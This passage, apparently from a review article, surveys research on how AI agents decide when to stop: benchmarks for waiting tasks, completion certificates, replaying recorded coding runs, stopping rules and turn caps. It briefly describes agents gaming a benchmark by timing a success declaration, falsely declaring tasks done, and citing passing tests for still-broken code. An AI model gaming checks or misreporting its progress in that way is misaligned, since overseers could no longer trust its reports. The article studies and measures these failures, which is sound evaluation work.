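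*Push Your Agent* also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, which could look up the verifier's status during the run. Each completed 7 of 9 tasks with a target of 50 items, but only 3 of 9 with a target of 100. Adding a progress checklist to the prompt didn't change these numbers. The success rates don't show whether the failed runs stopped early or ran out of resources, and nine tasks per condition are enough to detect only large differences.

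### Waiting for an event

Some tasks require an agent to wait for an event it can't speed up, such as the arrival of an email. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email client and a stock-trading site. A server plays a script of events over ten minutes, and the agent declares the task done by opening a form for contacting the user. In 38 passive tasks, the agent only watches for an event, such as a share price reaching $520. It passes if it opens the form any time after the event, and fails if it opens the form earlier or not at all. In 42 active tasks, the agent also has to do something, such as open messages to look for an attachment.

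An agent that knew the length of the simulation could pass most passive tasks by always declaring success after nine and a half minutes. To penalise this strategy, Maldaner and colleagues included 20 no-operation tasks, which look like the others except that the event never happens. An agent passes these tasks only if it is still working when the simulation ends.

The events occur at random times between 10 and 600 seconds, so the late declaration would pass about 36 of the 38 passive tasks and none of the 20 no-operation tasks, or 62% of all 58. An agent that never opened the form would pass every no-operation task and no passive ones. An evaluator therefore needs both success rates, because an agent can do well on either one without recognising whether a task is finished.

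The results also depended on how the agent waited. One version of the harness had a sleep tool, which pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds. The other had a tool that checks the page every second and calls the model only when the text has changed.

| Model and waiting tool | Passive tasks passed | No-operation tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, page watcher | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 76% | 70% |
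| GPT-4o, page watcher | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 53% | 100% |

GPT-4o with the sleep tool never declared a no-operation task done, but it also failed nearly half the passive tasks. GPT-5.4 with the sleep tool failed some no-operation tasks by using the form to tell the user that it had found no message of the kind they were waiting for. It stopped too early by the benchmark's standard but made no false claim. The form offers only one way to end a run, so SentinelBench can't distinguish "the event has happened" from "I have looked and found nothing". VIGIL's report has separate statuses for success and failure, which could have allowed that distinction.

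Longer waits widened the gap between the tools. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 passed 69 of 100 with the page watcher and 56 with the sleep tool, mostly because it gave up early when using sleep. The median cost of a task was $0.48 with the watcher and $4.65 with sleep. On the tasks it passed, the agent typically reacted sooner with sleep, 39 seconds after the event compared with 55, but few users would pay about $4 more per task for that.

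No-operation tasks also reward the agent for watching a page where nothing will happen, regardless of the cost. A real user might prefer to hear after half an hour that no message had come. Testing whether agents give up sensibly on tasks they cannot complete requires a different design. SentinelBench's conditions also persist once they are met, as Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues acknowledge in a separate article, *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*. A late declaration that a condition is met is therefore still true, whereas it would be false if the condition were a share price dip that lasted only a minute.

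### Requiring evidence before the agent may stop

A harness can use a similar check during a run to prevent false declarations. Liu calls the method evidence-carrying termination. Before the run, someone writes a contract that lists the claims the final answer must contain, which people, places or dates they concern, and which calculations the agent may use. The harness records every tool result in a ledger. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that gives, for each claim, a value, the ledger entries that support it, and the calculation that produces the value from those entries.

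A fixed program then checks the certificate:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and this ledger.
2. It contains every required claim and no forbidden ones.
3. Each cited entry exists, comes from a successful tool call, and covers the right subject and period.
4. Repeating the calculation on the cited entries gives the claimed value.

If any check fails, the program returns "continue" with the reason. For example, if a user asks how much a shop's sales rose from March to April, the certificate has to cite the figures for both months and name subtraction as the calculation. The third check fails if the agent has fetched May's figure by mistake, and the fourth fails if it has subtracted wrongly.

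Liu first tested the program on 36 artificial data tasks, planting eight kinds of fault in each, such as a missing part of the answer or an altered number. None of the resulting 288 records justified stopping. The program accepted none of them, while the main comparison, the rule-based core of an existing critic, accepted 252. This difference overstates the certificates' advantage, because the rules were very permissive and Liu chose faults that match what the program checks. A language model that read the whole record accepted only 56, but it also refused to let the agent stop in 18 of 36 faultless cases.

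In a second experiment, the agents could continue after a refusal. Liu started 66 runs from an incomplete state and found 40 unsupported stops under the existing critic and its surrounding control software, but none when certificates were used. In the 18 runs with three new fault types, there were 6 unsupported stops under the existing system and none with certificates.

Certificates had a much smaller effect on how often agents finished the work. Agents reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs with certificates and 92 without. These totals include another 66 runs that started with all the necessary evidence. The certificates prevented false declarations, but 35 runs with them still ended without a supported answer. Certificates also added about 4,650 tokens per run, which cost a quarter of a cent.

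A valid certificate proves only that the recorded tool results support the claims in the contract. A tool may have returned outdated or false data, and the software that fills the ledger may have recorded it wrongly. The contract may also require too little. For the leap-year repair, it might require a passing run of the project's tests, which the agent could cite even if the code still handled the year 2100 wrongly. *Bounded Loops* (2026) also depends on the quality of its checks. It proves that no step of a run can reach "done" without a recorded pass, but a lenient check will pass bad work. Some harnesses use a second model to judge whether the goal has been met, which avoids writing a precise contract but makes the verdict less predictable.

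Certificates don't prevent late stops either. An agent that has all the evidence at step 14 can submit it at step 60, and the certificate will be just as valid. A refusal also doesn't mean that further work would be worthwhile, since the missing evidence may be impossible to get. Liu leaves it to a separate rule to decide when a run is stuck.

### Tasks without a finish line

If the evaluator knows when a task is finished, they can identify a false or missed declaration of completion without forcing the agent to continue. They still don't know whether an agent that stopped short would have finished using a reasonable amount of resources. PushBench's gate provided some evidence on this only because it made agents continue.

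Pass/fail scoring against a fixed target also implies that partial work has no value. In PushBench, an agent that delivers 99 of 100 items fails, just like one that delivers none. That suits a user who must process every record in a backlog, but a user who wants examples for a presentation may be almost as happy with 90. If the last ten items would take as long as the first 90, stopping at 90 could be better for that user, even though the benchmark counts it as a failure.

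Much of the work people give to agents has no definite end. A literature review can always cover another paper, and a program can usually be made a little faster. An evaluator could impose a threshold, such as 30 papers or a 20% gain in speed, but that would test whether the agent noticed the threshold, not whether it stopped when further improvement was no longer worth the effort. *Push Your Agent* acknowledges a related limit. Its tracking harness needs a verifier during the run, so it doesn't directly apply to work that only a person can judge at the end.

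Bug repair falls between these cases because the evaluator can use hidden tests to judge whether the task is finished, but the agent can't see them. The evaluator has to score the agent's patches from earlier points in the run to measure how many resources its further checking uses and how often that checking helps.

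## Cutting recorded runs short to price earlier stops

A recorded coding run contains every patch the agent had along the way, so an evaluator can work out, without calling the model again, what would have happened if the agent had submitted one of them earlier. Yang and colleagues call this anytime evaluation because it treats the current patch as the answer an anytime algorithm returns when interrupted.

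### Replaying a run

Yang and colleagues process each run in five steps:

1. They restore the project to its state at the start of the run and execute the recorded commands in order.
2. They save the agent's patch after every command. For newer runs, they saved it while the agent was working.
3. They run the hidden tests on each distinct patch.
4. They add up the token cost to each command, using the pricing formula given earlier.
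5. They apply a stopping rule to the record, find the command at which it would have ended the run, and look up the patch, the test result and the cost at that point.

The record below is invented and continues the leap-year example.

| Command | What the agent did | Agent's own tests | Hidden tests on the current patch | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Tested patch A | Pass | Fail | $0.10 |
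| 12 | Handled the year 2100, which produced patch B | Not run | Pass | $0.14 |
| 13 | Tested patch B | Pass | Pass | $0.16 |
| 17 | Tested patch B again | Pass | Pass | $0.22 |
| 30 | Submitted patch B | Not run | Pass | $0.45 |

Under the first-pass rule, the agent submits as soon as its own tests pass. Here it would submit patch A for 10 cents and fail. Under the twice-passed rule, the agent waits until the same patch passes twice in a row. It would submit patch B at command 17 and succeed, for 22 cents instead of 45.

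Neither rule uses the hidden tests, which are used only to grade the outcome. The harness identifies a self-test by its command, such as a call to pytest (a Python testing tool), and counts it as passed if the output shows passing tests and no failures.

Replay requires commands that give the same results the second time. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) avoided this requirement by placing a program between the agent and the model. The program copied the patch each time the agent waited for the model's reply, and they ran the hidden tests after the run ended.

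### When a replayed stop equals a live one

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, replaying a rule on recorded runs gives the same distribution of results and costs as running it live. The rule may use only what the agent or the harness had observed by the time of the decision, and it may only end the run or choose among the patches produced so far. The record must preserve the observations, patches and token counts that the rule and the evaluator use.

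The proof relies on the agent reading the same text up to the stop with or without the rule. The agent is therefore equally likely to issue the same commands, and the rule only removes what comes after the stop.

Changing the prompt changes the model's input, so the agent may act differently from the first step. A retrained model may act differently even on the same input. In either case, the old runs no longer show what the agent would have done before the stop, so the evaluator needs new runs.

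The error from ignoring this can be large. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) limited how many turns (calls to the model) a coding agent could take on each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and told the agent after each turn how many it had left. With a cap of 44 turns, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 60 tasks. They also estimated the result without the reminder by taking uncapped runs and counting every run that needed more than 44 turns as a failure, which gave only 24 solved tasks. An agent that is told how many turns remain can submit a patch before they run out, but the agent in the uncapped runs had no reason to submit early.

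*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) needed new runs for a similar reason. Its method adds a summary of a similar, solved issue to the agent's prompt and has the agent rate its confidence after each edit or test, so that the harness can end the run early. Across three agents and two models, the method cut costs by 19% to 55%, and the success rate never fell by more than 0.2 points. Those figures include whatever help the agents got from the summaries, so they don't isolate the effect of stopping early.

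Replay takes little compute, so it can still be a first screen for a method that will eventually need live runs. *Divergent Paths* (2026) cuts runs short during training and uses a predicted outcome as the reward, which changes what the model learns. It first tested its thresholds on completed runs with known outcomes, counted the wrong predictions, and then used the best settings in live training.

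Yang and colleagues checked their replays by comparing each run's final patch with the recorded one. The patches matched in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, and they excluded the other three. A matching final patch makes serious errors unlikely, but it doesn't prove that every intermediate patch was reproduced correctly or that a test with random behavior gave the same result twice.

### What agents do after their tests pass

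Yang and colleagues analysed about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks. They ran all eight in mini-SWE-agent, a small harness in which the agent acts by running shell commands. They also ran their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, in SWE-agent, which has its own file viewer and editor and asks the agent to review its work before submitting. They used only tasks whose reference solution passed the hidden tests in their sandbox.

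| Agent | Runs in which its own tests passed | Share of those runs' cost that came after the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent | 90% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent | 60% | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46% | About 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | About 40% |

In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands after the first pass, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In 80% to 87% of these runs, it then submitted the patch it already had. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests passed, so it had reason to check further, and not all of the extra work was an overrun.

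Qwen3-Coder, the two Gemma 4 models and GLM-4.7-Flash had a passing self-test in at most 6% of their runs. Qwen3-Coder still often kept working after it had a correct fix. Cim and colleagues measured how long agents continued after their first correct patch, whether or not they had tested it. In successful runs in mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder typically took 37% of its steps after that point. It usually checks its fixes with its own scripts, which Yang and colleagues' detector doesn't count as tests, so a rule that waits for standard tests to pass could rarely have cut its runs short.

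Cim and colleagues also tested two commercial models in the OpenHands harness. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically reached a correct patch at step 9, then took 10 more steps, which made up 54% of the run. GPT-6 Luna took 6 more steps after reaching a correct patch, or 36% of its run. In the settings where the extra steps were broken down by activity, 48% to 63% of them went to verification and another 15% to 29% to looking through the project.

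These are shares of steps. The share of cost is probably higher, because the model processes a longer history at each later step. With Laguna-XS.2, another open model, the context grew by 78% between the first correct patch and the end of a typical successful run.

### Why comparing a run with itself is more precise

If an evaluator runs the agent once with a stopping rule and once without it, the randomness in the model's output affects the two results separately and can hide a small effect of the rule. Statisticians describe the uncertainty of such a difference with the formula

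Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

A is the result with the rule, B is the result without it, Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which is large if A and B tend to succeed and fail together. When A and B come from separate runs of the same task, they covary only because the task's difficulty affects both. In anytime evaluation, they come from one run and share everything up to the stop, so they are nearly always equal. Yang and colleagues counted 414 runs that a rule would have stopped, and in 400 of them the hidden tests had the same result at the stop as at the end. These counts were made before a later correction to the scoring.

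Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from which questions a benchmark contains from the noise that comes from the model's random choices. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves about half needs a lead of 11 percentage points to be significantly better than another if the evaluator ignores that both answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces the required lead to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. For two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified, Wang found that the noise from random choices was about six times as large as the noise from the questions. Comparing a recorded run with a shortened copy of the same run removes most of the noise from random choices without any averaging.

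| Agent | Standard error, same runs | Standard error, separate runs | How many times as many tasks separate runs need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | 0.40 points | 2.68 points | 46 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | 1.28 points | 2.58 points | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.88 points | 3.94 points | 20 |

These figures from Yang and colleagues are for the twice-passed rule with two runs per task. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value. The benefit is smallest for SWE-agent because the rule changes more outcomes there, so fewer differences are zero.

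The top row uses 178 tasks and has a standard error of 0.40 points. An evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a change that is at least 2.8 times the standard error, so detecting a 2-point change requires a standard error of about 0.71. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, the evaluator would need 178 × (0.40 / 0.71)², or about 56 tasks.

Yang and colleagues contrast this with the 1,184 tasks needed to detect a 2-point difference between a retrained agent and the original when each runs live twice per task. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. But the two numbers are for different interventions. Testing the twice-passed rule itself, with one live run using the rule and another without it, would take roughly 2,500 tasks, judging by the standard error in the table.

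### What a stopper with hindsight could save

Yang and colleagues calculated two hindsight bounds on how much any stopping rule could save. Each bound is the savings possible for a rule that uses the hidden-test results for the whole run.

The narrower bound allows stops only where the agent's own tests have passed. It picks the earliest such point with a correct patch, or the cheapest such point if the patch is never correct at any of them. In the invented run, this means stopping at command 13, for 16 cents. The wider bound allows a stop after any command, so the same run stops at command 12, for 14 cents. If a run never produces a correct patch, the wider bound puts the stop after the first command. Neither bound loses a success that the full run would have achieved.

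For Qwen3.6-27B, the narrower bound is 57% of the total cost in SWE-agent and 25% in mini-SWE-agent. It is 17% to 19% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and 8% for Qwen3.5-9B. Agents whose own tests rarely pass could save at most 5%.

The wider bound on savings ranges from 73% to 90% for the agents whose intermediate patches were scored in full. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent it is 75%, of which 39 points come from ending successful runs as soon as the patch is right, often before any test has confirmed it. The other 36 come from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed at their first command. No usable rule could save that much, because the agent can't tell that early that a run will fail. Still, better recognition of success alone would leave almost half of this theoretical saving unrealized.

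Dividing a rule's saving by the narrower bound's shows how close the rule comes to that bound. The twice-passed rule achieves 68% to 77% of the bound's saving for three models in mini-SWE-agent and 95% in SWE-agent. The 95% overstates how well the rule stops runs, because some of the saving comes from ending runs in which the agent would have gone on to repair its patch. The rule's success rate in SWE-agent is 4.4 points below the bound's.

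### A cheaper agent that may be slightly worse

Yang and colleagues designed the twice-passed rule on one set of Qwen3.6-27B runs in mini-SWE-agent and then tested it on others.

| Runs | Cost saved | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 712 runs on which they designed the rule | 17.5% | +0.7 points |
| 230 runs on new tasks from the same two projects | 23.1% | −1.7 points |
| 156 runs on tasks from seven other projects | 17.6% | −1.3 points |
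| 386 further runs on the tasks in the two rows above | 22.8% | −1.0 points |

The rule seemed to improve the agent on the runs used to design it, but on every later set it lost successes, though the saving persisted. The first-pass rule saved more, between 24% and 31%, but lost up to 3.9 points.

The 386 further runs were the main replication. Yang and colleagues had recorded the rule and the criteria in a dated internal log beforehand. One criterion was non-inferiority, which requires evidence that any loss is smaller than the largest the researchers would tolerate, here 2 points. The rule passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies above −2. An ordinary significance test checks for evidence of a difference, and a small or noisy experiment can fail to find one even if the loss is serious.

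Suppose the estimated change is −1.0 points. With a standard error of 0.4, the interval runs from −1.8 to −0.2, so the rule passes even though it is almost certainly a little worse than running to the end. If the standard error is 0.6 instead, the interval runs from −2.2 to +0.2. The rule then fails, although there may be no loss.

The twice-passed rule initially passed this test in the replication, but it failed after a correction to the scoring lowered the estimate from 0.0 to −1.0. Its loss may therefore be larger than 2 points.

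Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on V, the value of a success. On the set of 178 tasks, an average run by this agent cost the equivalent of 175,000 uncached input tokens. At 3 dollars per million, saving 22.8% of that is worth 12 cents. Lowering the success rate by 1 percentage point costs 1% of V, so the rule would pay only if V were less than about 12 dollars. If the true loss were 2 points, the limit would be 6 dollars. This counts only tokens, but stopping earlier would also save waiting time, which Yang and colleagues didn't measure.

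An evaluator can use the same records to choose how many passes to wait for. In SWE-agent, each further pass on an unchanged patch, up to the fourth, raised the success rate by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. At the same token price, a success had to be worth at least $2.40 to $25, depending on the pass and the set of tasks, to justify waiting for another pass. In mini-SWE-agent, waiting beyond the first pass was rarely worthwhile.

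### How often the agent would have repaired its patch

A stopping rule changes the result of a run only if it ends that run, the agent would later have changed the patch, and the change would have altered the verdict of the hidden tests. Yang and colleagues turn this into an exact formula:

change in success rate = −(r × u × δ)

- r is the share of all runs that the rule stops.
- u is the share of stopped runs in which the final patch differs from the patch at the stop.
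- δ is the net repair per change. Among stopped runs whose patch later changed, it is the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong.

The formula comes from subtracting each run's result at the end from its result at the stop. The difference is zero in every run that the rule does not cut short and in every run whose patch is the same at both points. The remaining runs are a fraction r × u of the total, and their average difference is −δ by definition.

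For the twice-passed rule in SWE-agent, u was 0.40, δ was 0.08 and the success rate fell by 2.8 points. This implies r = 0.028 / (0.40 × 0.08), or about 0.88, which matches the share of runs in which the rule fired. Out of 1,000 runs, the rule would stop 880. If allowed to continue, the agent would have changed its patch in 352 of those, for a net gain of 28 successes.

In mini-SWE-agent, δ was 0.07, almost the same as in the other harness, but the agent changed its patch in only 10% of stopped runs. The loss over all runs, including those used to design the rule, was 0.3 points. The same model therefore lost far less from an early stop in mini-SWE-agent, mainly because it kept editing less often, while each edit was about equally useful in both harnesses.

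The first-pass rule in SWE-agent lost 5.4 points because it cut off later repairs. Between the first pass and the end of the 386 runs, 24 wrong patches became right and 3 right ones became wrong, a net gain of 21, or 5.4% of the runs. About two thirds of the runs' cost came after the first pass.

A developer can measure r, u and the saving without hidden tests, because they depend only on when the rule fires and whether the patch changes, but measuring δ requires knowing which patches are correct. Yang and colleagues tried to predict each agent's loss using δ from the other agents. For the twice-passed rule, the predictions were off by 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.50 for the best simpler method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

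The predictions failed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because its later changes did more harm than good. Its δ was −0.18, so the formula gives a gain. The twice-passed rule raised the model's success rate by 0.9 points while saving 13.5% of the cost, and the first-pass rule raised it by 1.7 points while saving 19.0%. These estimates come from 229 runs, and the twice-passed rule's gain could easily be chance because its standard error is 0.88 points.

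*Coherence Collapse* (2026) describes how an agent can lose a correct patch. In one run, the agent's patch at turn 34 was identical to the reference solution. Fourteen steps later, the agent attempted the same fix again but replaced a larger block of code and accidentally deleted a line the program needed. In another run, the agent kept its correct edit from turn 48 but added a refinement at turn 70 that made the tests fail.

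Cim and colleagues found that between 1% and 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with a wrong one, including 4% for GPT-6 Luna. These figures don't establish whether stopping early would help overall, because they cover only what happened after a run had reached a correct patch. A real stopping rule would also stop some runs with a wrong patch that the agent would have repaired, and δ includes both kinds of run.

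### Telling, asking and training the agent to stop

Yang and colleagues first tested whether a different prompt could get the agent to stop earlier by itself, which would make a stopping rule in the harness unnecessary. The standard prompt for mini-SWE-agent ends by asking the agent to test edge cases. They replaced this with an instruction to submit once the fix worked and the relevant tests passed. Costs fell by only 8.4% and runs became about one step shorter, so the agent's extra checking wasn't mainly a response to the prompt.

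They also asked the agent, when its tests first passed, whether it wanted to submit. It said yes in 6% to 7% of 439 cases, and it mostly ignored the question and issued another test command. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, its patch was already correct. Continuing may still have been reasonable, since a patch with a 30% chance of being faulty may deserve another check. But the agent gave nearly the same answer whether or not the patch was correct, so its answers were of little use for deciding when to stop.

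A second copy of the model, which was given only the issue, the patch and the test output, was also cautious, judging that 160 of 272 correct patches needed more work. Stopping when this judge approved saved 14.0% after counting the judge's own cost, compared with 20.8% for the twice-passed rule on the same runs. Both rules lost half a point.

Training the agent to stop worked better than the external rule. Yang and colleagues cut the agent's own runs at the point where its tests had passed twice on one patch, and trained the model to submit there. They combined 215 examples of stopping with 896 of the agent continuing normally, so that it wouldn't learn to stop everywhere. They then ran the retrained agent on 256 new tasks without the rule. Over six repetitions of the training, it saved an average of 30.0% and lost an average of 1.2 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of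 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2. As with the rule, they couldn't establish non-inferiority.

Three control experiments indicate what the model had learned:

- Training on the same runs without the examples of stopping saved nothing.
- When the examples told the model to stop at random points, it gave up almost everywhere and solved 2.2% of tasks.
- When the examples came at realistic times but not after a passing test, the success rate was 14.6 points lower than with the proper examples.

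The model had therefore learned to connect stopping with the test results, not just to produce shorter runs. It also picked up the rule's weaknesses. In SWE-agent, the retrained agent saved 56.9% but lost 3.2 points, about as much as the rule lost on the same tasks.

### Turn caps

Limiting the number of turns doesn't require judging the patch. Gao and Peng set each model's cap from its uncapped runs, for instance at the number of turns within which three quarters of those runs had finished (the 75th percentile). The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each model solved.

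| Model | No cap | Cap with reminders | Same cap without reminders, from recorded runs | Cost saved with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 | 71 | 63 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 65 | 54 | 68% |
| GPT 4.1 | 62 | 57 | 54 | 38% |

Gao and Peng recommend this cap as a good compromise and suggest that mild time pressure helped Gemini. The savings are large, but the experiment is too small to show how the cap affected success rates. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a difference between two agents on 100 tasks is nearly 5 points at these success rates, so chance alone could explain Gemini's 2-point gain. Chance could also hide a real loss for the other two.

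A tighter cap clearly hurt performance. Only a quarter of the uncapped runs had finished within that limit. Under the cap, Gemini solved 26 tasks and submitted no patch for 63.

Yang and colleagues applied the 75th-percentile cap to their recorded runs of Qwen3.6-27B. If every run that reached the cap counted as a failure, the cap saved 13% to 21% and lost 8 to 16 points. If the harness instead submitted the current patch at the cap, the loss was at most 4.3 points. On the same runs, the twice-passed rule saved 18% to 23% and lost less than 3 points. All of these figures use the original scoring. A cap applies whether or not the patch works, so it may cut off one agent mid-repair while letting another retest a finished patch.

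This comparison puts caps at a greater disadvantage than Gao and Peng's experiment did, because a replay can't include the reminders. In their table, the reminders recovered between 3 and 11 tasks out of 100. A fair comparison of the twice-passed rule and a cap with reminders would need live runs of both.

Replay also can't measure the effects of the flexible cap that Gao and Peng prefer, in which the agent starts with a low turn limit and receives a message granting extra turns if it hasn't finished by then. Starting at the median number of turns and extending to the 75th percentile cost 12% to 24% less than allowing the higher limit from the start. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 2, again too few to distinguish from chance.

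### Stopping when the drafts no longer change

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* applies the same method of cutting recorded runs short to a loop in which one model writes an answer and another criticises it. The loop ran for six rounds on each of 60 test questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several passages. Every stopping rule then chose among the same six drafts for each question. A language model scored each draft from 0 to 1.

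The semantic rule converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance between consecutive drafts. It stops the run after two small distances in a row.

| Stopping rule | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the meaning settles | −38% | −0.004 |
| Also ask a judge about quality each round | +129% | −0.004 |
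| Always stop after three rounds | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always return the first draft | −86% | +0.030 |
| Pick the best draft with hindsight | +170% | +0.115 |

The semantic rule lowered the average score by almost nothing, but scores varied too much for it to pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.02. It also did no better than stopping after three rounds, which was cheaper. Extra rounds didn't improve answers to these questions, so nearly any early stop would have looked good. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rule stops at the right time when more work does help.

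The version with a judge used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because it judged every draft. A stopping rule reduces total token use only if it saves more tokens than it uses to decide when to stop. *StopLoss* (2026) replays coding runs to test a monitor that stops those likely to fail. It therefore counts the resources the monitor itself uses, as well as the successful runs it would have cut off.

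Choosing the best draft with hindsight raised quality by 0.115, which suggests that an early draft was often much better than the last. Part of this gain probably comes from noise in the scoring, because the highest of six noisy scores will usually be well above average even if all six drafts are equally good.

### Stops that came too early

Anytime evaluation can compare the actual stop only with earlier ones. Run D from the first section ended a few steps short of a correct patch, so a replay of it contains no correct patch. Stopping even earlier would therefore appear to save steps without making the result worse, and the evaluation would not show that the agent stopped too soon.

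The hindsight bounds have the same limitation. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, 36 points of the possible saving came from abandoning runs that had not succeeded by the time the agent stopped or reached its 250-step limit. Some of those agents may have been close to a solution, and the recorded runs don't show what continuing would have achieved. Yang and colleagues found that when a task's first run had failed, a second, independent run succeeded only 16% of the time, but starting again isn't the same as continuing from a nearly finished patch.

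## Making agents continue after they have stopped

An evaluator can test whether an agent stopped too soon by making it continue. Unlike a replay, this requires new model calls, and the evaluator must decide how long to keep the agent working and which of its results to count.

### The experiment step by step

1. The evaluator lets the agent work normally until it tries to stop, then saves a checkpoint. The checkpoint needs to hold the files, the whole conversation and any running processes, because otherwise the agent would use its extra time to rebuild them.
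2. The evaluator scores the saved work with hidden tests and doesn't tell the agent the result.
3. The harness resumes from the checkpoint and refuses the stop. It can simply return control to the agent or send a short message to go on, though the message may itself change what the agent does.
4. The evaluator scores the work again at costs fixed in advance, for example after every further $0.50 of tokens, machine time and waiting. If the agent tries to stop again, the harness refuses again.
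5. The evaluator averages the results over many stops, and compares the gain in success rate, multiplied by V, with the extra cost.

The experiment has to include runs that stopped with correct work. If evaluators resume only failed runs, they can't measure how often extra work turns a success into a failure. The agent had to decide whether to stop without knowing whether it had failed, so evaluators need to count both the failures that extra work fixes and the successes it breaks.

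Fixing the costs in advance prevents the evaluator from choosing the most favorable stopping point after seeing the results. It also makes the average payoff from continuing a lower limit on the continuation value, W, because the agent could have worked for another dollar and then submitted. If the extra dollar pays for itself, the agent stopped too early on average. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the agent was right to stop, because it might still have come out ahead by continuing and choosing a sensible moment to stop in each run.

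### Using the latest result or keeping the earlier one

Suppose 100 agents work on the leap-year bug and 70 of them stop with a correct patch. The evaluator then makes each agent spend another dollar. The agents repair 6 of the 30 wrong patches and break 4 of the 70 correct ones. The benefit depends on which patch the harness submits:

| Patch that counts | Successes | Gain | The extra dollar pays if a success is worth more than |
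|---|---|---|---|
| The latest | 72 | 2 points | $50 |
| The one the agent prefers after running its own tests | 74 | 4 points | $25 |
| The better one according to the hidden tests | 76 | 6 points | About $17 |

The second row is for the case where the agent's tests reveal every repair and two of the four breakages. If a success is worth $20, the agents stopped too early according to the last row and at the right time according to the other two.

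The first row applies to a harness that submits whatever is in the project folder, and the second to one that stores every candidate and lets the agent choose. The third row is a hindsight bound. Its gain can't be negative, because the evaluator can always choose the patch from the original stop. By this measure, even an agent that edited at random would eventually seem to benefit from continuing.

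Forced continuation also needs a large sample. In this example, 6 runs improve, 4 get worse and 90 stay the same, so the standard error of the 2-point gain is about 3.2 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size would require about 1,950 stops. Resuming several copies from each checkpoint reduces the noise from the model's random choices.

### Why a larger budget isn't the same experiment

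A simpler approach is to give the agent more time and see whether it does better, but the agent may not use the extra time. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small language model that could continue text but hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Each agent had ten hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, to train the model to score as high as possible on a given benchmark. The researchers also tried a 20-hour limit, but abandoned the longer runs because the agents often stopped well before the ten-hour mark.

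The researchers also tried shorter limits. After one hour, agents had raised the models' average score to about 10% to 12%, compared with 7.5% for untrained models. Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max continued to improve up to ten. Because the researchers set the limits, this was a true experiment on time limits, but it can't show what an agent that chose to stop after three hours would have gained from a fourth.

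A larger budget can also change what an agent does long before it stops. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran agents on machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. They gave an agent running on a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro different time budgets, with almost identical prompts. After the same number of hours, the quality of its best submission differed considerably depending on its total time budget. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the agent adjusts how long it explores different approaches based on the time available.

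A 20-hour run can differ from a ten-hour run even in the first ten hours. Forced continuation keeps everything before the stop the same, because the agent reaches its stop under the original budget.

### Agents that stop with resources left

PostTrainBench is a useful place to look for early stops because there is no score at which an agent is finished. The best agent in the original results, Claude Opus 4.6, brought the models to an average of 23.2%, while the versions that the models' own developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1%. Nearly every agent thus had room to improve its result, yet many stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two to three hours. Rank and colleagues also report average times for two agents at different reasoning settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts:

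| Agent | Reasoning setting | Time used out of 10 hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Medium | 53 minutes | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 1 hour 39 minutes | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Low | 3 hours 45 minutes | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 4 hours 3 minutes | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 5 hours 29 minutes | 17.2% |

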